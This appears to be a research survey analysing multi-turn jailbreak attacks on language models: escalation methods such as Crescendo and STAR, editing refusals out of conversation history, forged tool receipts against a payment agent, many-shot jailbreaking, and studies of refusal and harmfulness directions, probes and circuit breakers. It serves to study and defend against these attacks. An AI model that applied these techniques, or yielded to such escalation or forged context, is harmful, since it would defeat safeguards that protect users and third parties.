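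Requiring three judges to agree can only lower a success rate, so the differences between attacks matter more than the fact that every rate fell. Foot-in-the-Door lost 59 to 69 points on each of the four models, while Crescendo lost 5 to 9. Zhang and colleagues attribute the largest losses to permissive judges, which accept partial answers as successes. The three-judge requirement may slightly exaggerate the weakness of Foot-in-the-Door, because the attack stops once its own judge accepts an answer, even if continuing could have produced a fuller one.

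Foot-in-the-Door also produced the strongest results for escalation in *SoK*. That study used a different judge, so its figures would not necessarily fall as far, but its 71% success rate on GPT-4o deserves some caution. An escalating conversation contains more partial answers than a series of refusals, so a judge that is lenient towards partial answers would exaggerate the advantage of escalation over persistence. That advantage is probably real, since the gap was at least 35 points on every model, but its size is uncertain.

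*MT-JailBench* does not include persistence or single-turn attacks, so it can't show how much Crescendo gains from building up gradually. It does rule out a very large number of tries as an explanation for Crescendo's success.

### Editing the conversation history

An experimenter can also keep the last message fixed and change what comes before it. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with an attack called STAR. It opens by giving the model a professional role and restating the harmful request in milder terms, then continues for up to seven turns. When the model refuses, STAR can replace the refusal in the history with a harmless substitute, so the model does not see the refusal at the next turn. An attacker can edit the history this way through a developer interface that accepts the full history with each message,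 but usually not in an ordinary chat window.

STAR succeeded on 94.0% of 100 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B. Removing the history, so that the model received each question as a separate single-turn query, lowered the success rate by 25.5%, the largest effect of removing any one component. Removing the role lowered it by 17.8%, and removing the milder restatement lowered it by 11.6%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues take the first of these results as evidence that the attack relies on accumulated context. The same result also means that roughly 70% of the attacks succeeded without any. The attacker still had the role, the milder wording and several tries, which were enough for most requests. Accumulated context raised the success rate, but much of the attack's success came from things that fit in one message.

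The researchers then took completed histories, altered them, and asked the same final question each time. Because the question and the number of tries stayed the same, any change in compliance had to come from the context:

- Shuffling the scenes of the conversation substantially reduced compliance, although the content was the same.
- Cutting each scene to its first 30% or 50% also reduced compliance.
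- Keeping only the last scene produced more compliance than keeping the last two.
- Inserting a refusal reduced compliance wherever it appeared. The effect was strongest when the refusal came late or replaced the opening scene.

The shuffling result supports the view that order matters, but shuffling does more than remove any escalation. STAR's history reads as a continuing story, so shuffling also makes it incoherent, and a model may be less likely to continue a story that no longer makes sense. A cleaner test would compare two coherent histories, one that escalates and one that doesn't.

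Length explains these results poorly. If more text generally weakened safety behavior, two scenes should have worked better than one. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the middle of the conversation acts as noise when its opening is missing. The effect of inserted refusals also helps explain why persistence was so ineffective in *SoK*, where each failed attempt left another refusal for the model to read.

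Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack does not need to wear down a model's safety behavior gradually, because a strong opening can move the model from refusing to complying at once and later turns keep it there. They base this partly on measurements of activity inside Llama-3-8B. The conclusion fits STAR, which they designed to have a strong opening, and STAR is enough to show that a multi-turn attack can succeed without slow erosion. A Crescendo conversation that begins with an innocent history question may work differently.

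### Sending the whole conversation at once

If separate turns matter, an attack should get weaker when the attacker combines its messages into one. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. They disguised harmful requests by replacing key words with innocent ones and telling the model how to decode them, then sent the same content in one message or split over several. By the researchers' own reading of the replies, the prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time in one message and 24.1% of the time over several, averaged over eight models.

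The prompts that worked often differed between the two formats. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful prompts worked only when divided and 8.3% only when whole. On GPT-3.5, no successful prompt worked only when divided, and a third worked only when whole. Gibbs and colleagues therefore argue that developers should test both formats. Their argument is reasonable, but they labeled only 382 prompts across all eight models, so these percentages come from few successes. Some prompts would also have given different results if the researchers had sent them twice in the same format.

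This experiment tests only the number of messages, because dividing a coded request doesn't escalate it. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *M2S*, tested real multi-turn attacks by combining the user's messages from each human-written conversation in MHJ into a single prompt, without the model's replies. They tried three fixed layouts for the messages, and the table shows how each model responded.

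| Model | Original conversation | Range across the three layouts | Best layout for each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |

Ha and colleagues emphasize that the single-message version was up to 17.5 percentage points more successful than the original conversation. That figure compares three tries with one, because it uses the best of three layouts for each conversation, chosen after seeing the results. With only one layout, the single message did better than the conversation in six of 12 comparisons, once by only 0.1 points. On Llama-3-70B, all three layouts did worse than the conversation.

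Even without the best-of-three advantage, the combined messages kept most of the original attacks' success, losing at most 7.8 points in any layout. They also used much less text, averaging about 1,100 tokens compared with 2,700 for the full conversations. This is hard to explain if the attacks worked mainly by filling the context or by getting the model to build on its own earlier replies.

Two differences in the comparison favor the combined prompts. Ha and colleagues scored only the last reply in each original conversation, but the single reply to a combined prompt could contain answers to every step, giving the judge more text that might count as harmful. MHJ's creators also wrote their later messages in response to other models, so the original conversations may not have suited the models in this test. On GPT-4o mini, the share of replies with the maximum harmfulness score fell from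 31.7% with the original conversations to between 15.6% and 22.9% with the combined prompts, so the model gave less complete help even when the ordinary success rate held up.

The experiment also starts with attacks that had already succeeded as conversations. The attackers may have needed the back-and-forth to discover what to say, but once they had found it, someone else could usually succeed by sending it in one message.

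Even if a single message can carry the same attack, dividing it over several turns may still help it get past a filter. Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of the classifier that Salmani and Lewis used, failed to flag 66.1% of the original conversations but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the combined prompts, depending on the layout.

### One technique in a payment benchmark

Most of the experiments so far used older models and AI judges. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) used neither. Uchibeke ran a public contest in which people tried to trick an AI agent at a simulated bank into sending money to recipients its rules did not allow. He replayed the contest's 4,371 attacks to 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model received either the attacker's last message alone or the full sequence of messages. An attack succeeded if the money moved, so no judge had to interpret the reply.

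Uchibeke's company makes the authorization check that the benchmark evaluates. The relevant comparison tests the models without that check, at the three levels of the contest where the rules allowed payments to some recipients and forbade others. Attacks rarely succeeded. The last message alone caused 10 forbidden transfers in about 39,000 tests, and the full sequence caused 130 in about 37,500.

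One category of attack accounts for 112 of the 130 transfers behind this apparently large multi-turn advantage. Almost all of those 112 came from 103 attempts in eight contest sessions, in which the attacker included a forged tool result saying that the bank had already verified the recipient. The technique worked on seven of the 14 models, though not on Fable 5.1 or Astra. In the remaining categories, the full sequences caused 18 forbidden transfers and the last messages caused 9. The rate was still about twice as high for the full sequences, but the difference is weak evidence because there were so few transfers.

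Uchibeke suggests that a model shown a forged receipt believes the check has already happened. This does not require the attacker to lower the model's resistance step by step. When the forged receipt was in an earlier message, replaying only the last message would have removed the receipt along with the build-up, so the comparison would be between an attack with the receipt and one without it. The benchmark did not test a single message containing the full sequence, which would have separated the effect of the receipt from the effect of the gradual build-up.

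Payment fraud is a different task from obtaining harmful text, and Uchibeke cautions against applying the result to multi-turn attacks in general. The result is still a reason to report success separately for each technique, because an average over thousands of attacks can make long conversations look broadly more dangerous when one trick accounts for most of the difference.

### What separate turns still add

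Separate turns have a clear advantage over a single message because the attacker can read each reply before deciding what to send next. In *SoK*, Li and colleagues tested three versions of X-Teaming, all limited to seven turns and the same number of retries. The version that followed one fixed plan succeeded 27% to 77% of the time, depending on the target model. When an attacking model could read the whole conversation and choose among several plans, the rate rose to between 47% and 98%. The gain was 20 to 28 points across the four target models, though some of it may have come from having more plans available.

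Zhang and colleagues similarly found that Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks that adapt each message to the previous reply, were the most successful on every model when all attacks had the same budget and judge. Replacing the component that writes Crescendo's messages weakened the attack more than changing how it handled retries or when it stopped.

Conversations written in advance can also lose their effect as models change. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, compared them with a method that learns from the tested model's replies. After a few thousand queries, that method succeeded on average 45%, 19% and 77% of the time on three tasks, the last being to obtain harmful answers. Fixed test conversations from existing benchmarks produced few or no model failures.

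An attacker needs several exchanges to learn from a model's replies, but those exchanges don't have to be in one conversation. PAIR also uses each reply to improve its prompt, but it sends each new version in a fresh conversation that doesn't include the earlier attempts. An attacker could therefore develop an attack over many exchanges and then send the finished version as a single message.

The experiments suggest that organized context has an effect beyond simple repetition. Slightly rewording a refused request achieved little in *SoK*, while changing only the history before a fixed question changed the answer in the STAR experiments. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's test, some models also complied far more often when the same final message followed a conversation. It is much less clear that the context has to build up over many separate turns, since most of the MHJ attacks worked in one message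 and most STAR attacks worked without any history. Settling the question would require sending the same escalating content in one message and in many, with and without the model's own replies, and allowing the same number of tries each time.

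## What changes inside a model as a conversation escalates?

The experiments described so far changed what a model read and recorded how it replied. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can also record the numbers it computes between reading and replying. The two most direct studies of these numbers during multi-turn attacks seem to disagree. In one, the model represents the same harmful answer as less harmful when more of the conversation comes before it. In the other, the numbers for harmful and harmless conversations become easier to tell apart as the conversations go on.

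### Activations, directions and probes

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called its activations. In Llama-3-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. A token's activations also carry information from earlier text but not later text.

The list can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, so the difference between two lists has a direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. For each of 13 open models, they averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

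r = (average on harmful instructions) − (average on harmless instructions)

They calculated this at every layer, for each formatting token between the user's instruction and the model's reply, and kept the version that controlled refusal best as the refusal direction. If r̂ is this direction scaled to length one, then r̂ · x is a single number measuring how far the activations x lie along it.

To check that the direction affects behavior, Arditi and colleagues changed the activations while the models ran. Removing the part of each activation x that lies along the refusal direction, x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂, made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refuse. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B, a small Google model, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

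Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports up to five perpendicular directions that each control refusal, and mixtures of them also control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity between these directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. So even when the reading on one refusal direction is low, something else in the model may still promote refusal.

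Refusing a request is also different from recognizing that it is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identified a direction for harmfulness, distinct from the one for refusal. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while at the last formatting token before the reply, they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

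Zhao and colleagues then asked models whether a given harmless instruction could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The unchanged answer is harder to interpret because "No" is also a typical refusal word, and the researchers describe the refusal direction as mainly making such words more likely. The change to "Certainly" is better evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how a model assesses a request. Saying a model "recognizes" harm is shorthand for this kind of internal difference.

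A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers run the model on labeled examples, record its activations, and train the probe to predict the labels from them. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Google DeepMind uses them in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

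A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports probes that were more than 98% accurate on familiar kinds of data, but on Llama-3.1-8B they caught only 7.5% to 41.7% of the harmful requests in two other collections. The researchers also replaced the harmful content of requests while keeping the sentence pattern, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The Llama probes still flagged 75% to 91% of these harmless requests. When the researchers reworded the harmless requests, accuracy rose to at least 96% on the two collections they retested, so the probes had mostly learned how harmful requests are phrased.

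### Why circuit breakers did little against Crescendo

The hardened copy of Llama-3-8B that Bullwinkel and colleagues attacked uses circuit breakers, a defense that Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. Circuit breakers disrupt the model's activations when it begins to produce harmful text. To train them, developers use one set of harmful requests with harmful answers and another set of ordinary exchanges. On the harmful set, they penalize the new model for having activations similar to the original model's on the same text:

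loss = max(0, cosine similarity of the original and new activations)

The loss is zero once the two sets of activations are perpendicular. A second part of the training keeps activations on ordinary exchanges close to their original values. The hardened model may refuse a harmful request in the normal way, but if it starts to comply, its text can become incoherent. When Bullwinkel and colleagues asked it directly for a post promoting self-harm, it produced a string of repeated words and symbols.

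Circuit breakers had held unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%, but they lowered Crescendo's success rate by only 10 percentage points, from 64.2% on the original model to 54.2%. The effect varied by goal, with success falling from 55.6% to 7.1% for firebomb instructions but rising from 52.9% to 62.5% for an illegal firearm conversion. These changes for individual goals are very uncertain because each goal was tested with at most 20 attacks per model.

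### The same answer after more of the conversation

To find out why the defense failed, Bullwinkel and colleagues examined five successful Crescendo conversations. They gave each conversation's final, harmful answer back to the model as text to read, and varied how many of the most recent turns came before it. In the Winter War conversation, the shortest version contained only the answer and the question before it, which asked how the Finns made the weapon. Longer versions restored the earlier turns one at a time. The answer's wording never changed, so any change in the model's activations on the answer had to come from the earlier text.

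The researchers then used a probe to classify each token of the answer as harmful or benign. They had trained the probe on activations from 4,800 single-turn exchanges, half harmful and half ordinary, taken from the data used to build the circuit breakers.

As the researchers restored more of the conversation, the share of tokens classified as harmful tended to fall in both the original and the hardened model. The largest drop usually came when they added the second-to-last turn. The firearm conversation was an exception, possibly because it was unlike the harmful examples in the training data. By this measure, the same answer looked much more harmful inside the model when the researchers replaced the whole history with a direct request for the harmful content.

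Putting the whole exchange into one user message made almost no difference to these shares, and four of the five combined messages still got a harmful answer from the hardened model. This fits the experiments in which attacks kept most of their success when merged into one prompt. It also suggests that the model gives no special weight to having written the earlier replies itself, since the combined message presents them as the user's text.

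The content of the model's earlier replies sometimes affected its final answer. When Bullwinkel and colleagues blocked the final answer from drawing on those replies, leaving only the user's messages, the share of harmful tokens rose in some conversations, including one about making an illegal drug. The share changed much less in others, so the user's messages were probably the main influence in those cases.

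Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that because each Crescendo message lacks openly harmful content, the activations stay in a region associated with harmless text and trigger neither refusal nor the circuit breakers. By the last turn, the context contains everything the model needs to give the harmful answer. This would explain why a defense that depends on harmful-looking activations does so little against the attack.

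The evidence for this explanation is limited to five conversations, one type of attack, and two versions of one small model. The probe's test accuracy of at least 99.7% may also overstate how well it can judge new replies. The researchers describe splitting the data at random by token, so tokens from the same reply could appear in both the training and test sets.

The probe's training data also contained no multi-turn conversations. Adding any history, even an unrelated chat about gardening, might move the activations away from the single-turn examples and lower the count. Placing harmless turns of the same length before the same answer would test this. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may be measuring something other than the model's representation of harm.

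### Harmful conversations become easier to identify

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) recorded activations at the last token of each user message, before the model replied. Their broader study covered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three automated attacks: Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorAttack, which approaches a harmful goal through a network of related characters.

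They calculated a harmfulness direction from the last turns of conversations by subtracting the average for harmless goals from the average for harmful ones. The training data had 100 goals of each kind, paired by topic. They tested how well the direction separated new conversations, based on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals, at early, middle and late turns. They measured separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

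Separation improved as the conversations progressed, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. It was best when the model read the full conversation. Removing the earlier turns or merging everything into one user message generally made it worse. Merging had made almost no difference in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study of the answers.

Husieva and Alvarez also calculated a direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones and found it had little in common with the harmfulness direction. They conclude that multi-turn attacks can succeed even though the model's activations register the harm, and that registering it is only weakly connected to whether the model refuses.

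The second part of that conclusion is less certain. Husieva and Alvarez call their success-or-failure direction "refusal-related", but an automated judge assigned the labels by scoring how harmful the last reply was. An attack can fail without a refusal, for example when the model gives a vague or useless answer. The study therefore shows that harmfulness is weakly linked to an attack's outcome, which is only a rough proxy for refusal.

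The improvement in later turns is also partly to be expected. Crescendo begins with innocent questions, so its early messages contain little harmful content to detect, and Husieva and Alvarez themselves suggest that later messages may be more explicit. A direction calculated from final turns should also work best on late turns.

The test may also have been easier because the harmless and harmful goals covered different subjects. The harmless goals included cooking a turkey and naming the members of the US Supreme Court, while the harmful ones included building weapons and committing fraud. Pairing the training goals by topic reduces the risk that the direction reflects subject instead of harm, but a test with matching topics would have been stronger. The directions for different attacks had only low to moderate similarity, so each may partly reflect the style of one attack.

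### How both findings could be true

The two studies use different measures, which alone could explain much of their disagreement. Bullwinkel and colleagues count tokens on the harmful side of a fixed boundary, while Husieva and Alvarez compare harmful conversations with harmless ones. Suppose harmful single-turn requests score 8 and harmless ones score 2, so a probe's boundary is set at 5. If long conversations lower all scores, a harmful conversation might score 4 and a harmless one 1. The probe would classify both as benign, even though they are still easy to tell apart.

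The probes' training data makes such a shift more likely to matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes only on single-turn exchanges, and Husieva and Alvarez trained theirs mainly on the ends of multi-turn conversations. Husieva and Alvarez also tried directions calculated from single requests, with and without harmless filler turns before them. These were less reliable than the direction from attack conversations, so a probe trained on single requests may well miss harm in a long conversation that another probe could find. Kramár and colleagues found a similar problem at Google DeepMind, where probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. Training on more varied data helped, but did not fully solve the problem for multi-turn conversations or jailbreaks.

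Token position is another possible explanation. Activations at the end of the user's message may reflect what the user seems to want, while those in the answer may reflect what the text is about. A history lesson about a weapon could follow a suspicious series of questions and still resemble ordinary history writing. The activations would then indicate harm in the request but not in the answer.

However, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found roughly the opposite pattern in single-turn attacks. It measured harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the answer. When an attack reworded the harmful request, the harmfulness reading was low at the end of the prompt but high in the answer. When an attack gave the model a persona, the reading was high in both places. When an attack disguised the request as a programming task, the reading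 was low at the end of the prompt and only moderate in the answer.

Position clearly affects the reading, but *HARC* gives no reason to expect answers to look more harmless than requests. If answers do look more harmless in Crescendo, something about the gradual conversation must be responsible. Otherwise, the training data and the choice of measure more likely explain the conflict.

The words just before the point where a probe is applied can change its reading. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it, and applied the probe at the end of the instruction. This raised detection AUROC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Asking the model to sort messages into "A" and "B", with no mention of harm, worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". David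 and Fomin don't claim that their probe measures true harmfulness, and the same caution applies to both studies of multi-turn attacks.

### Most of the drop in refusal comes at the first turn

If a conversation gradually wears down a model's tendency to refuse, readings along the refusal direction should fall turn by turn. Li, Zhang and colleagues took these readings in Llama-3-8B during STAR, the attack that opens with a professional role and a milder version of the harmful request. At the model's last layer, the reading was 2.35 for the original harmful request, 0.13 after STAR's first turn, 0.08 after the second, and −0.008 after the third.

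About 94% of the total drop came at the first turn, which is strong evidence against a steady decline in this attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the readings as a continuous decline, but their map of the model's activations over the conversation fits a sudden change better, with one large move away from the region associated with refusal, followed by small steps.

The first reading also comes from a different prompt, since STAR never sends the original request undisguised. The drop from 2.35 to 0.13 therefore shows the effect of replacing an undisguised request with a disguised one, which an attacker could do in a single message. This agrees with the earlier finding that most STAR attacks succeeded even without conversation history.

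The later changes are small and hard to interpret. Harmless conversations also tend to have low refusal readings, as Li, Zhang and colleagues point out, so a value near zero isn't a sign of an attack. Attacks can also succeed without readings falling that low. Readings stayed clearly positive under X-Teaming and ActorAttack, which succeeded on 85.5% and 79.0% of harmful requests to the same model, compared with 89.0% for STAR.

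In Crescendo, the refusal reading should start low because the opening question gives the model no reason to refuse, so the conversation would have little room to lower it. We therefore need to explain why the reading doesn't rise enough to cause a refusal when the questions become harmful.

These readings apply only to refusal. Other directions, such as the Assistant Axis, which tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant character, may change differently over a conversation.

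### An experiment that could decide between them

A better experiment would make both kinds of measurement on the same conversations. Researchers would record activations at the end of each user message and throughout each reply, then apply probes trained on single requests and probes trained on whole conversations. They would also need harmless conversations of the same length and on the same topics for comparison. If the harmful-token count also fell when harmless history came before a harmful answer, then Bullwinkel and colleagues' result would reflect conversation length more than escalation.

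However, measurements alone can't show which signals the model uses, because a probe might find evidence of harm that has no effect on the reply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. A harm probe gave nearly the same scores to prompts the model answered as to those it refused, so a strong harm signal was not enough to produce a refusal. Husieva and Alvarez's results are also correlational, and they recommend testing the results by changing the activations directly.

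*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) provides a method that researchers could adapt. It compares an unsafe model with the safe model it came from, and restores the unsafe model's reading along the refusal direction:

new activations = old activations + λ(α_safe − α_unsafe)v

Here *v* is the refusal direction, scaled to length one, and each α is the component of one model's activation along *v* for the same prompt. When λ is 1, this component equals the safe model's value, and everything perpendicular to *v* is unchanged. For a Crescendo conversation, the safe value could come from giving the same model the harmful request directly. Researchers could do the same with the harmfulness direction.

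Suppose the harmfulness reading late in a Crescendo conversation is lower than for the direct request, and restoring it makes the model refuse. This would suggest that the model had failed to recognize the harm but could still refuse once it did. If the reading is already as high as for the direct request, or if raising it has no effect, the problem lies between recognition and refusal. In that case, restoring the refusal reading should make the model refuse, even though raising the harmfulness reading does not.

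A refusal after such a change would not be enough evidence by itself, because a large enough push along either direction also makes models refuse harmless requests. The researchers would have to apply a push of the same size to matched harmless conversations and check that the model still answered. They would also need to test several attacks separately, since the single-turn attacks in *HARC* affected harmfulness and refusal in different ways.

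### Two failures that need different defenses

If a model doesn't detect the harm in a gradual conversation, further training to refuse blunt requests will probably help little. It needs training examples in which the harm is apparent only from the whole conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend defenses that target a model's activations in multi-turn attacks as well as single-turn ones. For circuit breakers, this would mean adding escalating conversations to the harmful training set. A separate safeguard could also detect harm that the model misses.

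If the model recognizes that a request is harmful but answers anyway, developers can use its internal activations to flag the request. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard that classifies requests by the activations that represent harmfulness, whether or not the model would refuse them. For the open model Qwen2, it was 75% accurate on harmful requests disguised with persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier.

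HARC, the method that Chua and colleagues propose, instead trains the model to refuse when it recognizes harm. For each harmful training request, it penalizes low readings on either direction:

loss = max(0, m − harmfulness reading) + max(0, m − refusal reading)

The loss is zero only when both readings reach the target *m*. HARC applies the same loss to the model's answers, in case the harm becomes recognizable only after the model starts writing. On harmless requests, training lowers both readings.

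HARC reduced the average success rate of four attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 43.0% to 9.2%. It also reduced mistaken refusals, measured on harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 10.9% to 3.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced the attacks' average success rate to 15.7% but raised mistaken refusals to 23.9%.

HARC did much less against the attack that disguises requests as programming tasks, reducing its success rate only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens an existing harm signal, and that this attack produces very little of one. They did not test HARC on Crescendo. HARC could have the same weakness there if Bullwinkel and colleagues are right that Crescendo keeps the model's activations looking harmless. But if Husieva and Alvarez are right, the later user messages should contain the signal that HARC needs.

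## How can many small inputs do what one large input cannot?

Several mechanisms might explain why small steps can succeed where a blunt request fails. A safeguard may limit each step without limiting the total. A model may treat each turn as a little more evidence that it should comply. Its refusal training may have included too few long conversations. Or agreeing to small requests may make a model more likely to agree to larger ones, as sometimes happens with people. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they imply different results when an experimenter reorders a conversation, inserts a refusal, or changes who wrote the earlier text.

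### A limit on each step does not limit the total

Suppose a conversation approaches a harmful goal in *n* steps, and *d*ₜ is the distance covered at step *t*. A per-step check blocks any step larger than a limit τ. If every step passes, the check guarantees only that

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≤ nτ

The right-hand side grows with the number of steps. An attacker who needs to cover a distance *H* can do so in about *H*/τ steps without exceeding the per-step limit τ, and halving that limit only doubles the number of steps. Limiting the total distance requires comparing the current state with a fixed reference, such as the start of the conversation.

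The arithmetic is certain, but it matters most when a safeguard measures how far each step goes beyond the last. A safeguard that checks each reply separately for harm could still catch the end of an escalating conversation, because the last reply contains the harmful answer. It would fail if that reply looked harmless out of context.

A step limit has mixed support as an explanation of the model's own behavior. It implies that a model would refuse after a large jump but not after small steps. Li and colleagues tested seven escalation schedules in *SoK*. The two that ended with a double-sized step were the least successful on Qwen2 but the most successful on Llama-3. Even allowing for the noise in these results, one fixed limit on step size can't explain both models.

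### How small changes in log-odds add up

If a model complies with probability *p*, the log-odds of compliance are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), using the natural logarithm. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. In the simplest account of accumulating evidence, each turn adds an amount *e* to the log-odds:

log-odds after n turns = starting log-odds + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

As an invented example, suppose a direct request starts at −5 and each of eight turns adds 0.8.

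| Turns so far | Log-odds | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | −4.2 | 1.5% |
| 4 | −1.8 | 14% |
| 6 | −0.2 | 45% |
| 8 | +1.4 | 80% |

Eight independent tries, each with a 0.7% chance of success, would produce at least one success only about 5% of the time. The turns of a conversation differ from independent tries because they build on each other instead of each starting again from −5.

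Every turn in this example contributes the same amount, but the first raises the chance of compliance by less than one percentage point and the seventh raises it by about 20. A tester who stopped after two turns would see almost no change, and one who watched the whole conversation might think the model had suddenly started to comply.

However, a single message containing all eight pieces of evidence in the example would also reach +1.4. This fits the finding that multi-turn attacks often keep most of their success when someone merges them into one prompt. By this account, a blunt request fails because it lacks the supporting text, not because it is a single message.

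The idea has a basis in theories of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context. Given a few English words with their French translations, for instance, a model will translate the next word. Some researchers describe this as Bayesian inference, in which the model starts with a weight on each kind of text it might be reading and updates the weights as it reads. For a conversation that could be one where the assistant complies or one where it refuses, Bayes' theorem gives

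log [P(comply | text) / P(refuse | text)] = log [P(comply) / P(refuse)] + the sum over turns of log [P(turn | comply) / P(turn | refuse)]

The first term on the right is the prior, or starting log-odds, which safety training lowers. The sum is the evidence from the conversation. Writing it as a sum assumes that the turns are independent once the kind of conversation is known.

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a formula for how a model's behavior changes with the number of examples. They first tested it on small models trained on artificial data. When they fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each curve, theirs best predicted the rest. On seven real chat models, it fitted about as well as formulas with no Bayesian basis, so they do not claim that language models are Bayesian learners.

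They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training as an assistant. According to their fitted formula, that training lowered the prior on harmful behavior, but enough harmful examples still brought the behavior back. The formula assumes every example supplies the same evidence, which is reasonable for a list of similar examples but much less so for a conversation.

Some turns count for more than others. In STAR, the attack that opens with a professional role, most of the fall in the refusal reading came at the first turn. Li, Zhang and colleagues also found that the association between the model's activations and later compliance peaked when the named expert was introduced there. They offer a Bayesian interpretation of both sudden and gradual changes, while noting that models need not literally do the calculation. Because this interpretation can fit either pattern, observing one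 of them gives it little support.

### What many-shot jailbreaking adds

A single-message attack provides the clearest evidence that many small pieces of text can add up. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues gave models a long invented dialogue in which an assistant answered one harmful question after another, followed by the question they wanted answered. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently across several tasks. For requests for malicious help, the rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

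The researchers measured how unlikely a model considered a particular harmful answer after *n* examples. They found a power law:

−average log P(harmful answer) = C × n^(−a) + K

*C* sets the starting difficulty, *a* controls how quickly the examples take effect, and *K* is the level the curve approaches as *n* grows. Each doubling of *n* multiplies the first term by the same factor, 2^(−a), so an additional example matters less when there are already many. In the invented conversation above, by contrast, every turn added 0.8. The power law also describes the probability of one exact answer, including its wording, so it does not convert directly into log-odds of compliance.

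The content of the examples matters as well as their number. Examples about discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to answer questions about deception, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception itself. This makes sense if the model is inferring what kind of assistant it is reading about, since varied examples suggest one that complies with anything, not just with requests on one topic.

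Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on tasks unrelated to safety, such as answering trivia questions. The attack may therefore rely on the same ability that lets models learn useful tasks from examples, which would make the attack hard to prevent without damaging that ability.

### A theorem on how long a prompt must be

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result about how much text it takes to bring out a behavior that training has suppressed. They treat a model's distribution over text, *P*, as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

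P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight on the bad part before the model reads any prompt. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 for very bad behavior to +1 for very good.

The proof needs two main assumptions. The bad part must have an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The two parts must also remain distinguishable: after any number of sentences drawn from the bad part, the next one must favor the bad part by more than β on average, measured as a log ratio of probabilities. Then for any small ε, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

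(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The formula is closely related to the log-odds example. The weight α sets the starting point, and β is a lower limit on the average evidence per sentence. With a starting weight of 0.7%, β = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 11 sentences. Making the bad behavior a thousand times rarer would add only about nine more, because the number of sentences depends on the logarithm of α.

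Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat. They trained a copy of the model to express disagreeable attitudes, sampled sentences from the copy, and gave them to the original as a prompt. They estimated from their measurements that about three sentences would change the original model's behavior, and it did change at roughly that length. Adding a prompt that encouraged good behavior delayed the change by about one sentence.

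The theorem is less worrying in practice than it sounds, because its assumptions are strong:

- Dividing a distribution into two parts is always possible on paper. The demanding assumptions are that the bad part stays bad and that the two parts stay distinguishable however long the text becomes.
- The theorem proves that a suitable prompt exists, and the construction draws it from the bad part of the model. Nobody can extract that part from a real model, so the experiment used the retrained copy as a substitute.
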